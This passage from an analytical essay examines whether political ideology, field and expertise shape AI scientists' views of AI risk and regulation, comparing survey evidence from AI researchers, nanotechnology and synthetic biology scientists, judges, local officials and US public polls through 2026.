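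"Industry" may be as broad a category as "life sciences". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at companies that build the most advanced models, four used to, and nine were academics. The interviews were about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors with less and less human involvement. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI would bring explosive growth.

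Views on regulation differed less clearly by employer. Participants were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. The interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how common each opinion is, because there were so few participants and the researchers found many of them through personal contacts and recommendations.

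### Gender and expectations of AGI

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8 percent of women named bias as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 4 percent of men. Nearly all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but women agreed more strongly.

In the Wisconsin survey, by contrast, men and other scientists did not differ significantly in perceived risk, although men expected slightly more benefit. The two findings are compatible if women worry about different harms but not about more harm overall. An average of four harms, like Bao's, would hide such a difference. It might also hide differences between fields, for example if engineers worry more about jobs and social scientists more about inequality.

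Researchers' expectations about what AI will become may also influence their views. In 2024, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Ten percent of those who disagreed named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 2 percent of those who agreed. Those who agreed named privacy more often (5 percent, compared with 2 percent) and were more supportive of rapid development.

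Scientists who expect AGI differ from those who don't in their worries and in the pace of AI development they prefer, and these differences may have nothing to do with politics. Bao did not use the scientists' forecasts of human-level AI to predict perceived risk. If liberals and conservatives have different expectations about AGI, those expectations could explain some of the association between ideology and perceived risk.

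### Scientists who use AI in their work

Bao did not ask about using AI, which is different from studying it. Arroyo-Machado, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and academic scientists in US universities*, surveyed 232 academics in six fields, including biology, chemistry and geography, between September and November 2023. Only 12 percent were in computer science and engineering, so most would not count as AI scientists.

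Sixty-five percent had used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and 40 percent had used it in teaching or research. Of those who used it for research, 84 percent expected to continue. Of those who did not, 41 percent had decided not to start. Users may have come to value AI through experience, or people who already expected it to be useful may have been more likely to try it.

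The academics wanted their own institutions to lead regulation. Eighty-eight percent thought universities should play a major role, and 56 percent thought the same of the federal government. In a separate question, 71 percent wanted the federal government involved in overseeing the use of generative AI. Universities and journals already set rules for teaching and research, so these answers do not mean that academics would trust a university to regulate an AI company. Arroyo-Machado and colleagues did not break down views on regulation by AI use or field, so their survey cannot show whether using AI changes people's views on regulation.

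The study does show how much opinions on regulation can depend on a question's wording. The researchers randomly gave respondents one of four versions. Two offered a choice between leaving regulation to industry and banning the deployment of generative AI until more research was complete. The other two added a middle option, in which the government would wait until that research was complete before regulating. One version of each kind also mentioned possible ethical and unintended consequences.

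| Answer | Two options | Middle option added | Two options, consequences mentioned | Middle option added, consequences mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban until more research | 50% | 8% | 55% | 28% |
| Leave to industry | 44% | 14% | 38% | 9% |
| Regulate after more research | – | 76% | – | 59% |

Adding the middle option cut support for a ban by 42 percentage points in one pair of versions and 27 in the other. Each version went to fewer than 80 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the change is far larger than the differences between fields or employers in the other surveys. None of the versions offered immediate regulation short of a ban, which many respondents might have preferred. A comparison between AI scientists and other academics could therefore be badly misleading if the two groups answered different questions.

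### Choosing work that fits one's politics

Field and ideology may be hard to separate because people choose their own work. A student who cares about racial inequality may be drawn to research on algorithmic bias, and one who admires the armed forces may be happy to design drones. For example, in an invented group of 200 scientists, everyone who works on the ethics of AI has a perceived risk score of 6, and everyone who works on computer vision has a score of 4.

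| | Work on ethics | Work on computer vision | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 liberals | 40 | 60 | 4.8 |
| 100 conservatives | 10 | 90 | 4.2 |

Liberals perceive 0.6 points more risk than conservatives on average, but the difference disappears among scientists in the same subfield. This does not necessarily mean that perceived risk depends on scientists' work rather than their ideology.

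That conclusion is right if people chose their subfield for reasons unrelated to their politics, and those who went into ethics then became more liberal and more worried through their colleagues and research. But if liberals chose ethics because of their politics and became worried through what they learned there, the conclusion is wrong. Ideology would have influenced their views through their choice of career, and comparing people within a subfield would hide that influence. The figures in the table would be the same in both cases.

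People may choose employers in the same way. A scientist who objects to surveillance is unlikely to apply to a company that sells face recognition, and one who comes to regret such work may leave. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than about funding for AI in healthcare and education, so many might avoid defence work if they could. Researchers who expect explosive growth may also be keener to join the companies trying to build systems that could cause it, which could partly explain why the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical of it.

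Bao does not report average ideology by field, subfield or employer, although the survey collected data on all three. Those averages would show whether liberal and conservative AI scientists do different work. If they do, explaining why would require following people from before they chose a specialism, or at least asking them what their politics were when they chose it.

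## Whether expertise weakens the influence of ideology

AI scientists' training may affect both what they think of AI and how much their politics influence their views on regulating it. Two hypotheses make opposite predictions about the second effect.

According to the professional judgement hypothesis, people trained in a field learn which facts bear on a question and attend to those facts whatever their politics. Liberal and conservative radiologists, for example, look for the same signs of a tumour. According to the motivated reasoning hypothesis, people tend to reach conclusions that suit their existing beliefs, and knowledge makes them better at doing so. A liberal AI scientist who expects AI to worsen inequality can name several algorithms that discriminated against poor applicants. A conservative colleague can respond with cases in which an algorithm was fairer than the officials it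 replaced. A liberal and a conservative with no training in AI would have less to say and might be less sure of their views.

If scientists' professional judgement outweighs their ideology, the relationship between ideology and views of AI should be weaker among AI scientists than among the public, and weakest among the most experienced scientists. If scientists engage in motivated reasoning, the relationship should be at least as strong among them as among the public, and the best-informed liberals and conservatives should disagree most. Bao's coefficients for ideology are small, between 0.07 and 0.11 in absolute value, but they don't show which prediction is correct because they might be just as small if the public answered the same questions.

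### Nanotechnology scientists on regulation

Researchers have tested the link between ideology and views on regulation more directly among scientists who work on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In May and June 2007, the University of Wisconsin Survey Center mailed a questionnaire to researchers who had written highly cited US papers in the field. From a list of 1,022 names, it received 363 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 39.5 percent. Most respondents were men, and 60 percent were chemists or physicists.

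The scientists rated separately how much they agreed that academic and commercial nanotechnology research should be regulated. The researchers added the two ratings and used ideology and other traits to predict the total.

Economically conservative scientists supported regulation less, while social ideology made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that scientists who think markets develop technology most efficiently may see less need for government to intervene. Team member Dietram Scheufele concluded that policymakers who ask scientists about inconclusive findings will get "both their professional judgment and their personal views", according to *What makes you think*, a post by NISE Net, a network of science educators.

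It's hard to tell how much ideology mattered. Together with gender, field and attitude to risk, it explained 15.7 percent of the variance in support for regulation. The researchers measured attitude to risk by asking respondents whether they agreed that advancing nanotechnology quickly is more important than protecting society from unknown risks. Anyone who agrees is already close to opposing regulation, so this item may account for much of the 15.7 percent. Bao later asked AI scientists about almost the same statement and treated their answers as opinions about regulation.

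The researchers also write that ideology mattered even after they controlled for perceived risks and benefits. But they report coefficients from before they added each group of traits to the model, so the coefficient for economic ideology is not adjusted for perceived risk.

*Attitudinal gaps* (2016), a later comparison of nanotechnology scientists with the public, suggests the opposite. Su, Cacciatore and colleagues had presented it at a conference as *Attitudinal Gap* (2013). Among the public, liberals and more religious people were more likely to support regulating both academic and commercial research, while people who paid more attention to the media were more supportive of regulating commercial research. Among scientists, support did not vary across the political spectrum, according to Bao. It depended instead on how they expected regulation to affect scientific progress. In both groups,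 people who perceived more risk relative to benefit were more supportive of regulation.

*Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology* (Ho, Scheufele and Corley, 2011) makes a similar comparison between experts and the public, but for perceived risk, perceived benefit and federal funding. The public used religious beliefs as a shortcut when judging risk, and experts used trust in scientists. Attention to science media was associated with perceived benefit in both groups, but more strongly among the public. Experts may therefore depend less on news than the public does, but they also use shortcuts when judging risk.

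Ideology also seems to influence specialists in other technologies. *Scientists versus Regulators*, a study of how experts judge the risks of nanomaterials, reviews earlier research on genetically modified organisms, chemicals and ecological risks. According to that review, experts' social and political values were often strong predictors of the risk they perceived, as were their field, employer and demographic traits.

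### Synthetic biologists and the public

Synthetic biologists engineer biological parts and systems to create new organisms or change existing ones. In *Scientists' and the Publics' Views of Synthetic Biology*, Howell, Scheufele and colleagues (2020) ran similar regressions on these scientists and on the public, so we can compare how strongly ideology predicts views in the two groups.

They found the scientists much as Bao did, by searching Web of Science for US-based authors. Of the 1,748 scientists they contacted, 46 percent completed the survey between November 2015 and January 2016, and 790 remained after they removed people who said they did not work in the field. The public sample was 808 US adults who had answered questions about synthetic biology in 2014.

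The scientists rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that synthetic biology is risky for society and that it is beneficial. Members of the public rated from 0 to 10 how risky and how beneficial it is. The table gives the standardised coefficients, with "n.s." for those not significant at the 5 percent level. Religious guidance is how much guidance people said religion gives them in everyday life.

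| | Risk, scientists | Risk, public | Benefit, scientists | Benefit, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic conservatism | −0.02 (n.s.) | 0.08 | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.19 |
| Social conservatism | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| Religious guidance | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

Ideology was clearly a weaker predictor of perceived benefit among scientists than among the public. The three values in the table explained an additional 1.9 percent of the variance among scientists and 7.9 percent among the public. The two groups' coefficients differed by 0.20 for economic conservatism and 0.17 for social conservatism, and these differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

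The results for perceived risk are less clear. The same values explained 0.6 percent of the variance among scientists and 1.7 percent among the public, so there was little ideological disagreement in the public for expertise to reduce.

Religion is an exception to the general pattern. More religious people expected less benefit from synthetic biology, and this association was about as strong among the scientists as among the public, although half of the scientists said that religion gave them no guidance at all.

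Socially conservative synthetic biologists expected less benefit from their technology (ideology coefficient −0.10), while socially conservative AI scientists expected more (0.10), so conservative scientists don't simply view all technology more favourably. Which side of politics is more enthusiastic may depend on what a technology is used for or what a questionnaire asks about it. Synthetic biology raises questions about whether humans should redesign living things, and half of Bao's benefit items concerned security.

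Howell and colleagues did not use ideology to predict opinions about regulation, but they cite a 2013 US poll in which Democrats were more likely to support government regulation of synthetic biology research and Republicans to support voluntary guidelines. They also cite a study which found that ideology was not significantly related to the public's support for the research itself. They suggest that the poll may reflect people's views on regulation in general more than their views on synthetic biology.

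In *Examining expertise*, Wirz, Howell and colleagues (2023) examined synthetic biologists' opinions about regulation, but concentrated on perceived risk, deference to scientific authority and views of the public. Scientists who saw less risk and deferred more to scientific authority tended to think that the regulations were sufficient and that citizens should not be involved. Those who saw more risk and valued the public's perspective favoured a more open system.

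Perceived risk is associated with views on regulation among both synthetic biologists and AI scientists. But ideology had no detectable association with perceived risk among the synthetic biologists, so it probably has little influence on their views of regulation through perceived risk. Conservative synthetic biologists might still oppose new rules because they distrust government.

### Why the results conflict

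The two studies of nanotechnology scientists may disagree because their models controlled for different variables. If economically conservative scientists oppose regulation because they expect it to slow research, a model that controls for the expected slowdown will hide the influence of their ideology.

*Attitudinal gaps* attributes scientists' views to their expectations about scientific progress, while the 2007 survey attributes them partly to economic ideology. Both explanations could be right, because a scientist may sincerely believe that a rule would delay an important discovery, and believe it more readily because they are generally suspicious of government. That would be motivated reasoning, but it would appear in a regression as professional judgement.

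Sample size is also a problem. With 363 respondents, a standardised coefficient has to reach about 0.10 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and nearer 0.12 if the model includes two ideology scales that overlap as much as Bao's do. If the true coefficient were 0.10, a survey of this size would miss it more than half the time. So one survey of nanotechnology scientists could easily find an association with ideology and another miss it, even if the scientists in both had the same views.

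The sample of synthetic biologists was about twice as large, but it could still be too small to detect weak associations. The true coefficient for economic conservatism and perceived risk could plausibly be between −0.09 and 0.05, which includes Bao's estimate of −0.07 for AI scientists. For social conservatism, the range is about −0.02 to 0.12, which excludes Bao's estimate of −0.11. The association between social conservatism and perceived risk therefore probably differs between the two groups of scientists, but the association for economic conservatism may not.

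Having few conservatives in a sample can also make ideology look weak. Only 6 percent of the synthetic biologists were conservative on social issues and 14 percent on economic ones, compared with 21 and 41 percent of the public. A standardised coefficient shrinks when people differ less on the predictor, even if each step along the scale predicts the same difference in their views.

The narrower spread of scientists' views can't explain the result for economic ideology. With answers grouped into liberal, moderate and conservative, the scientists' economic views were about nine-tenths as spread out as the public's. That would shrink the public's coefficient of −0.19 to about −0.17, but the estimate for scientists was 0.01. The difference in spread was larger for social views, and might account for up to half of the drop from −0.27 to −0.10.

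The wording of the questions may have made liberal and conservative scientists' answers more similar for reasons unrelated to expertise. The nanotechnology surveys asked about regulating research, and liberal scientists who want strict rules for industry may not want them for their own work. *Attitudinal gaps* found that scientists were less likely than the public to support regulating academic research, and in the 2007 survey scientists supported regulating commercial research slightly more than academic research. If self-interest reduces liberals' support for regulating research, ideology should predict views on regulating commercial applications better than views on regulating research. AI scientists are also more satisfied with the rules for research than with those for applications, so future studies of their ideology should analyze views on the two separately.

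### Judges, lawyers and law students

These surveys can't easily distinguish the effects of training from differences between the people who choose to train. They also can't show why two scientists disagree, since a liberal and a conservative may have read different studies. In an experiment, researchers can give professionals the same facts, vary only a politically charged detail, and see whether their answers change.

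In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) studied 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Earlier research had looked at ordinary citizens acting as jurors, who might see a protest as intimidating because its message offended them. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the new study, it was designed to find out whether judges had the same sort of bias.

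Kahan and colleagues gave participants two problems about how to interpret a statute. In one, participants decided whether an officer had violated a statute by alerting a family-counselling centre. Some read that the centre was anti-abortion, and others that it was pro-choice. The researchers compared the answers of people with different cultural outlooks, including egalitarian individualists, who favour equality and personal freedom, and hierarchical communitarians, who favour established authority and obligations to the community.

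When the centre was pro-choice, 52 percent of egalitarian individualists and 53 percent of hierarchical communitarians in the public sample found a violation. When it was anti-abortion, the groups diverged, and 60 percent of the egalitarian individualists found a violation. Kahan and colleagues describe this division as more modest than the one in the other problem, about littering.

The judges' and lawyers' readings of a statute did not vary with their cultural outlooks, but the law students' readings did, almost as much as the public's. The judges still had strong and conflicting values, and were as divided as other people about the risks of climate change and legalising marijuana.

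Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience give people what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", an ability to notice the features of a case that matter to its proper resolution. This supports the professional judgement hypothesis, but only for decisions that involve legal reasoning, because judges and lawyers had no special protection from the influence of ideology outside their expertise. Kahan and colleagues also cite evidence of motivated reasoning among the public, including the finding that people more disposed to careful, effortful thinking are more polarised over issues such as climate change and gun control.

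Both hypotheses could therefore be correct, depending on whether a question falls within someone's training. Howell and colleagues cite a similar example from medicine. Fleming and colleagues found that anaesthetists interpreted risk differently from the general public in situations related to their expertise, but not in unfamiliar ones. The researchers attributed this to experts relying less on mental shortcuts in familiar situations.

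The comparison of law students with lawyers and judges doesn't prove that experience caused the difference. Students who can't set their politics aside may be less likely to become judges, or may leave the law. Older people may also answer such problems differently from younger ones. Following the same students through their careers would separate these explanations. Agreement between liberal and conservative judges also doesn't show that they are right, since members of a profession can share a mistake. But it is some reassurance for a legislator who suspects political bias.

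### Officials and economists

Government officials know more about policy than most people, but they don't seem less divided by party. Lee and colleagues (2020) surveyed officials and the public about the facts of several politically controversial issues. According to Bao's summary, the officials' beliefs were more accurate, but the gap between Republicans and Democrats was about the same in both groups. Republicans were better informed on issues such as health care spending, and Democrats on issues such as climate change.

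Officials can know more than the public and still be just as divided by party. Suppose that 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans in the public answer a question about climate change correctly, compared with 80 percent of Democratic officials and 60 percent of Republican officials. Officials in both parties do better than their voters, but the gap between the parties is still 20 percentage points. Similarly, AI scientists could understand AI far better than the public does and still be just as divided by ideology.

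The result doesn't neatly fit either the strong form of motivated reasoning, which predicts a wider gap among the better informed, or professional judgement, which predicts a narrower one. It may also reflect officials' political ties more than their knowledge. Officials often depend on a party for their careers and hear its arguments every day, whereas AI scientists can ignore both parties without losing their jobs. Officials are also generalists, who may know a lot about health spending without being trained as health economists. AI scientists might therefore be less divided than officials on questions about AI, but the comparison gives little reason to expect the same on broader political questions.

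Economists would be a closer parallel, because they are researchers who often give advice on policy. Suppose a survey asked economists how much they agreed with statements about the economy, and randomly varied the name attached to each one. The wording would stay the same, so any average difference in agreement would have to come from the name.

Economists could reasonably give more weight to a hard-to-evaluate statement if it is attributed to someone with a good record. They might also favour mainstream figures out of respect for the profession's hierarchy rather than shared politics. These explanations would be less convincing if left-wing and right-wing economists reacted differently to the same change in attribution. That result would suggest that advanced training does not stop researchers from letting politics affect how they judge claims, even in their own discipline.

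Economics may be an unusually political science, since many of its questions concern taxes, trade and the role of government. Much of AI research has no such content. For example, a scientist's politics would be little help in deciding whether a new method trains a model faster. But questions about regulating AI resemble the disputes in economics more than they resemble AI scientists' usual technical work.

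### Which questions AI scientists are trained to answer

The judges in Kahan and colleagues' experiment had to interpret a law. Their profession has accepted methods for doing this, and a higher court can ordinarily correct their mistakes. AI scientists have no such method for judging whether existing rules are sufficient. Someone who has spent 20 years improving speech recognition may have no training in law or economics, and may never find out whether their prediction about inequality was right.

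AI scientists are trained to determine whether a face recognition system makes more errors with some groups of people. Whether police departments will buy the system anyway depends on budgets, courts and local politics. Technical knowledge can inform the moral question of whether the benefits to the police justify the errors, but it can't answer it. If the result for judges also holds for AI scientists, ideology should have little influence on their views about the error rate, more on their predictions about the police, and the most on their answers to the moral question.

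Most of Bao's questions are not technical. Predicting whether AI will threaten personal liberties or give some people too much power requires judgements about institutions as well as machines. The links between ideology and perceived risk among AI scientists are therefore compatible with the professional judgement hypothesis, because they may show only that the survey asked scientists about subjects outside their training. These links do not show that ideology also influences AI scientists' technical findings, and the judges' impartiality is not evidence that AI scientists' opinions about regulation are free of politics.

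Even on risks closer to their work, it's unclear what would make AI scientists experts. Howell and colleagues discuss Rowe and Wright's proposal to define experts by their known accuracy in judging the risks in question. Howell and colleagues consider this impractical for synthetic biology because the field is new and many judgements about it involve values. They instead count anyone with professional knowledge and close familiarity as an expert. The same difficulty applies to AI. Publishing a machine learning paper shows that someone can do research, but not that they are good at predicting its social effects.

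The Wisconsin survey contains data that could help test the two hypotheses. Bao asked scientists when they completed their highest degree and when they expected human-level AI, a more technical question than those about the eight risks and benefits. If the professional judgement hypothesis is right, ideology should predict scientists' forecasts less well than it predicts perceived risk, and it should matter less among scientists with longer careers. Age would complicate the comparison by career length, since older scientists also grew up in a different political climate.

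The specialists in AI ethics, about 16 percent of the sample, would be especially informative because they do study social effects. If they rely on their training instead of their ideology, liberal and conservative ethics specialists should disagree less about how risky AI is than liberal and conservative roboticists do. If knowledge mainly gives people arguments for views they already hold, the ethics specialists should disagree more. The comparison would be imprecise because there are only about 350 of these specialists, and probably few are conservative.

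An experiment would be more convincing than these comparisons. Researchers could show AI scientists the same proposed rule, for example a requirement to test medical AI systems before sale, and randomly attribute it to a Republican or a Democratic senator. They could do the same with a technical claim about how often such systems fail. If the senator's party changed the scientists' opinions of the rule but not of the claim, they would resemble Kahan's judges. If it changed both, their training would protect their judgement less than legal training appears to protect judges'.

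## How politically divided opinion on AI is

The party of a senator who proposes an AI rule is more likely to affect scientists' opinions of the rule if they already expect the parties to disagree about AI. Issues come to divide people through politicisation, in which parties take opposed positions and people learn which one their side holds. Climate change is so politicised in the United States that someone who knows nothing about climate science can still guess which climate policies a typical Democrat or Republican supports.

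Many people adopt their side's view once they know it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that on polarised issues, people tend to agree with their own party's politicians and rely less on arguments about the issue itself. AI scientists may do the same on questions outside their training, such as whether a law is strict enough.

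Politicisation should therefore make ideology a better predictor of experts' views, even if overall support for regulation among experts stays the same. For example, in a hypothetical group with equal numbers of liberal and conservative AI scientists, 60 percent of the liberals and 50 percent of the conservatives want stricter rules. Ideology accounts for 1 percent of the variance in their answers. After the parties take opposite sides, some conservatives come to distrust rules that Democrats promote, and some liberals stop worrying that rules will delay medical research. Support for stricter rules rises to 85 percent among liberals and falls to 25 percent among conservatives. Ideology now accounts for 36 percent of the variance, although support across the whole group is still 55 percent.

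The association between attention to political news and perceived risk could also change if the parties disagreed about AI. Attentive liberals might then hear mostly about AI's dangers, and attentive conservatives mostly about the danger of falling behind China. The effects on perceived risk could cancel out in a single coefficient for all scientists, like Bao's, so the coefficient might shrink even as the news began to influence scientists more.

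The Wisconsin scientists answered the survey before most politicians had much to say about AI. State legislators introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, according to Hatz and colleagues. If AI has become politicised since the survey, Bao's small coefficients for ideology may understate how strongly it predicts scientists' views in 2026.

### Views of AI science and climate science

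AI was much less politicised than climate science in early 2025, at least in how the US public saw the scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports surveys in which researchers asked members of a national panel how far they agreed with 13 statements about scientists' credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. They asked about climate science in November 2023, and about both AI science and science in general in February 2024 and February 2025. About 1,500 to 1,700 adults answered each time. The researchers then used respondents' ideology and the news outlets they followed to predict their average ratings.

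| | Climate science, 2023 | Science in general, 2024 | Science in general, 2025 | AI science, 2024 | AI science, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals' rating minus conservatives' (5-point scale) | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Variance explained by ideology | 31% | 20% | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| Variance explained by ideology and media exposure | 49% | 35% | 38% | 17% | 7% |

Ideology explained about 15 times as much of the variance in ratings of climate science as in the 2025 ratings of AI science. Ideology also predicted support for federal funding of climate science and of science in general, even among people who gave the scientists similar ratings. It did not predict support for funding AI research.

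The researchers measured media exposure in March 2023, so changes in people's news habits may have weakened its association with their later views. But that can't be the main reason the last figure for AI fell from 17 to 7 percent, because the figure for science in general rose slightly over the same year.

These ratings are of scientists, and someone can admire AI scientists while wanting strict laws for AI companies. Liberals rated AI scientists higher than conservatives did, even though liberal AI scientists see more risk in the technology than their conservative colleagues. The last round took place only weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, too early to show any effect of his administration's AI policy.

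### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local politicians in the US were already divided over AI regulation in 2022. Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships, and received 524 responses in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The first round overlapped with the Wisconsin survey, and the second came about six months after the release of ChatGPT.

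In 2022, 75 percent of Democratic officials but only 43 percent of Republican ones agreed that the government should regulate AI. By 2023 the figures were 84 and 68 percent, so the gap had narrowed from 32 points to 16. The difference between the two parties' increases could have been due to chance, and different officials answered in each round. But there was no sign that the arrival of ChatGPT had pushed the parties apart.

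The officials disagreed much less about what AI would do. Hatz and colleagues asked about 17 possible effects, including effects on jobs, surveillance and the probability of war between great powers. The parties differed significantly on only two, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were slightly more pessimistic about both.

If AI scientists were like these officials, ideology would have been a weak predictor of the harms they expected in 2022 and a much stronger predictor of whether they wanted government regulation. As politicians, the officials had more reason than scientists to know their party's usual view of regulation, but their answers show that a survey that asks only about risk can miss a political division over policy.

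Much of that division seems to have come from older disputes. Hatz and colleagues estimate that in 2022, Republican officials' support for rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair was about 0.6 points lower than that of otherwise similar Democrats, on a scale from −2 to 2. The gap was 1.3 points for higher corporate income taxes and 1.7 points for a universal basic income, both of which the survey presented as responses to AI. The parties did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules, which 80 percent of all officials supported. Hatz and colleagues warn that public opinion on AI could eventually divide along the traditional lines for and against regulation.

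### The party gap among the public

Only polls that repeat the same question can show whether the public has divided in this way. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) report answers to questions that Pew Research Center has asked repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of a survey by the University of Pennsylvania.

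| Percentage of each party | Democrats, earlier | Republicans, earlier | Democrats, later | Republicans, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (2023, 2025) | 46 | 59 | 51 | 50 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (2024, 2026) | 54 | 70 | 74 | 61 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (2024, 2026) | 59 | 60 | 65 | 53 |
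| Government has done too little to regulate AI (spring 2026, summer 2026) | 77 | 53 | 80 | 58 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (spring 2026, summer 2026) | 57 | 39 | 69 | 54 |

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. That gap disappeared between 2023 and 2025 because Democrats became more concerned and Republicans became less so.

The reversal in confidence in government probably had more to do with who was president than with AI. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and each party's supporters had more confidence when their own side was in power. AI scientists' trust in regulators may have shifted in the same way.

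The partisan gap over whether the government has done too little barely changed during 2026. The share of Republicans who thought it had done too little rose from 53 to 58 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance. In the summer, only 9 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too much, while 31 percent thought it had done about the right amount.

Opposition to data centres clearly increased. More than nine in ten summer respondents had also answered in the spring, so many people must have changed their minds. Opposition rose in both parties, slightly more among Republicans. Officials in Democratic New York and Republican Texas both responded by pausing permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

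It's harder to tell whether the parties have moved apart on how dangerous AI is. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47.0 percent of Republicans rated AI's risk to society at one of the top two of five levels. Less than a year later, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap seems to have grown from 2 points to 24, but the questions and response options differed. In the Annenberg survey that summer, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, a gap of only 5 points. The YouGov gap may partly reflect the election campaign that autumn and partly a tendency among Republicans to acknowledge risks without choosing the strongest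 description of them.

### Differences of degree and opposite majorities

Most Democrats and most Republicans can hold the same view on AI even when the gap between the parties is large. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In it, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points.

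The parties divide similarly over regulation. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation in early October 2026. Annenberg found similar shares, 80 and 58 percent, who thought the government had done too little. A Republican who wants stricter rules therefore agrees with most other Republicans and is under little pressure from them to think otherwise.

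Party also explains little of the variance in people's answers. With equal numbers in each party, a split of 80 to 58 percent would mean that party explains about 6 percent of the variance, compared with 36 percent in the invented example, where most liberals and most conservatives took opposite sides.

Majorities of Republicans and Democrats are most clearly opposed on whom they trust to regulate AI. In a Pew survey from March 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 56 percent of Democrats distrusted it to do so. Most Democrats (54 percent) trusted the European Union, compared with a third of Republicans. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI (54 percent compared with 34 percent).

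The size of the gap depends heavily on the topic. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. Annenberg found the same pattern in people's expectations for the next ten years:

| Expected impact of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
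|---|---|---|
| Negative for the environment | 58% | 37% |
| Negative for jobs | 66% | 50% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 74% | 65% |
| Positive for medical research | 57% | 57% |

If AI scientists divide along the same lines, a new survey might find that ideology predicts their answers about national security and inequality better than it did in 2022, but is still a poor predictor of how they expect AI to affect health.

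### Mixed signals from politicians and companies

People can learn their political side's view of AI only if that side has one. In 2026 the most prominent figures on the American right disagreed with one another about AI, and some companies asked for more restraint than the government wanted.

The Trump administration favoured rapid development and argued that a slowdown would help China. It relied mainly on voluntary measures. In an executive order of 2 June, Trump asked developers to submit their models to the government for security reviews, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. In the autumn, he announced that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to safety principles such as working with independent auditors. Reuters reports that the agreement listed no consequences for companies that did not comply.

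Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator who sits with the Democrats, and Steve Bannon, a hard-right ally of Trump, both called for federal action. Congress had not agreed on legislation by October. Leaders of companies developing the most advanced models wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but the Republican president opposed a slowdown. In a September poll, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

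Voters don't seem to regard AI as either party's issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Texas television station KSAT. A third of Republican voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

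A conservative AI scientist in 2026 could therefore agree with Trump about China or with Bannon about federal action, and might work for a company whose chief executive wanted a slowdown. These mixed signals should limit how well ideology predicts views on regulation. If Republican politicians united behind the president's position, ideology could predict those views much better within a few years.

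### Why the polls can't stand in for AI scientists

In 2022, the American public and AI scientists divided over AI in opposite directions. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, while conservative AI scientists perceived less risk than liberal ones. Democrats have since become the more worried party on several questions, so the public now looks more like the scientists did in 2022, but public polls do not show what scientists think now. Two possible reasons for the 2022 difference are that conservatives who dislike AI avoid the field, and that scientists recognised earlier than the public which concerns about AI fitted their politics.

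Neither of the more recent expert surveys, by O'Donovan and colleagues and by Dreksler and colleagues, relates ideology to views on regulating AI in general.

The most direct way to test whether ideology now matters more would be to repeat Bao's questionnaire with a new sample of US-based AI authors. With about 2,200 scientists in each survey, researchers could distinguish a change of roughly 0.08 in either ideology coefficient for perceived risk from chance. They could therefore detect a doubling of the social ideology coefficient, from −0.11 to −0.22, but could easily miss a doubling of the economic ideology coefficient, from −0.07 to −0.14.

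## From correlation to cause

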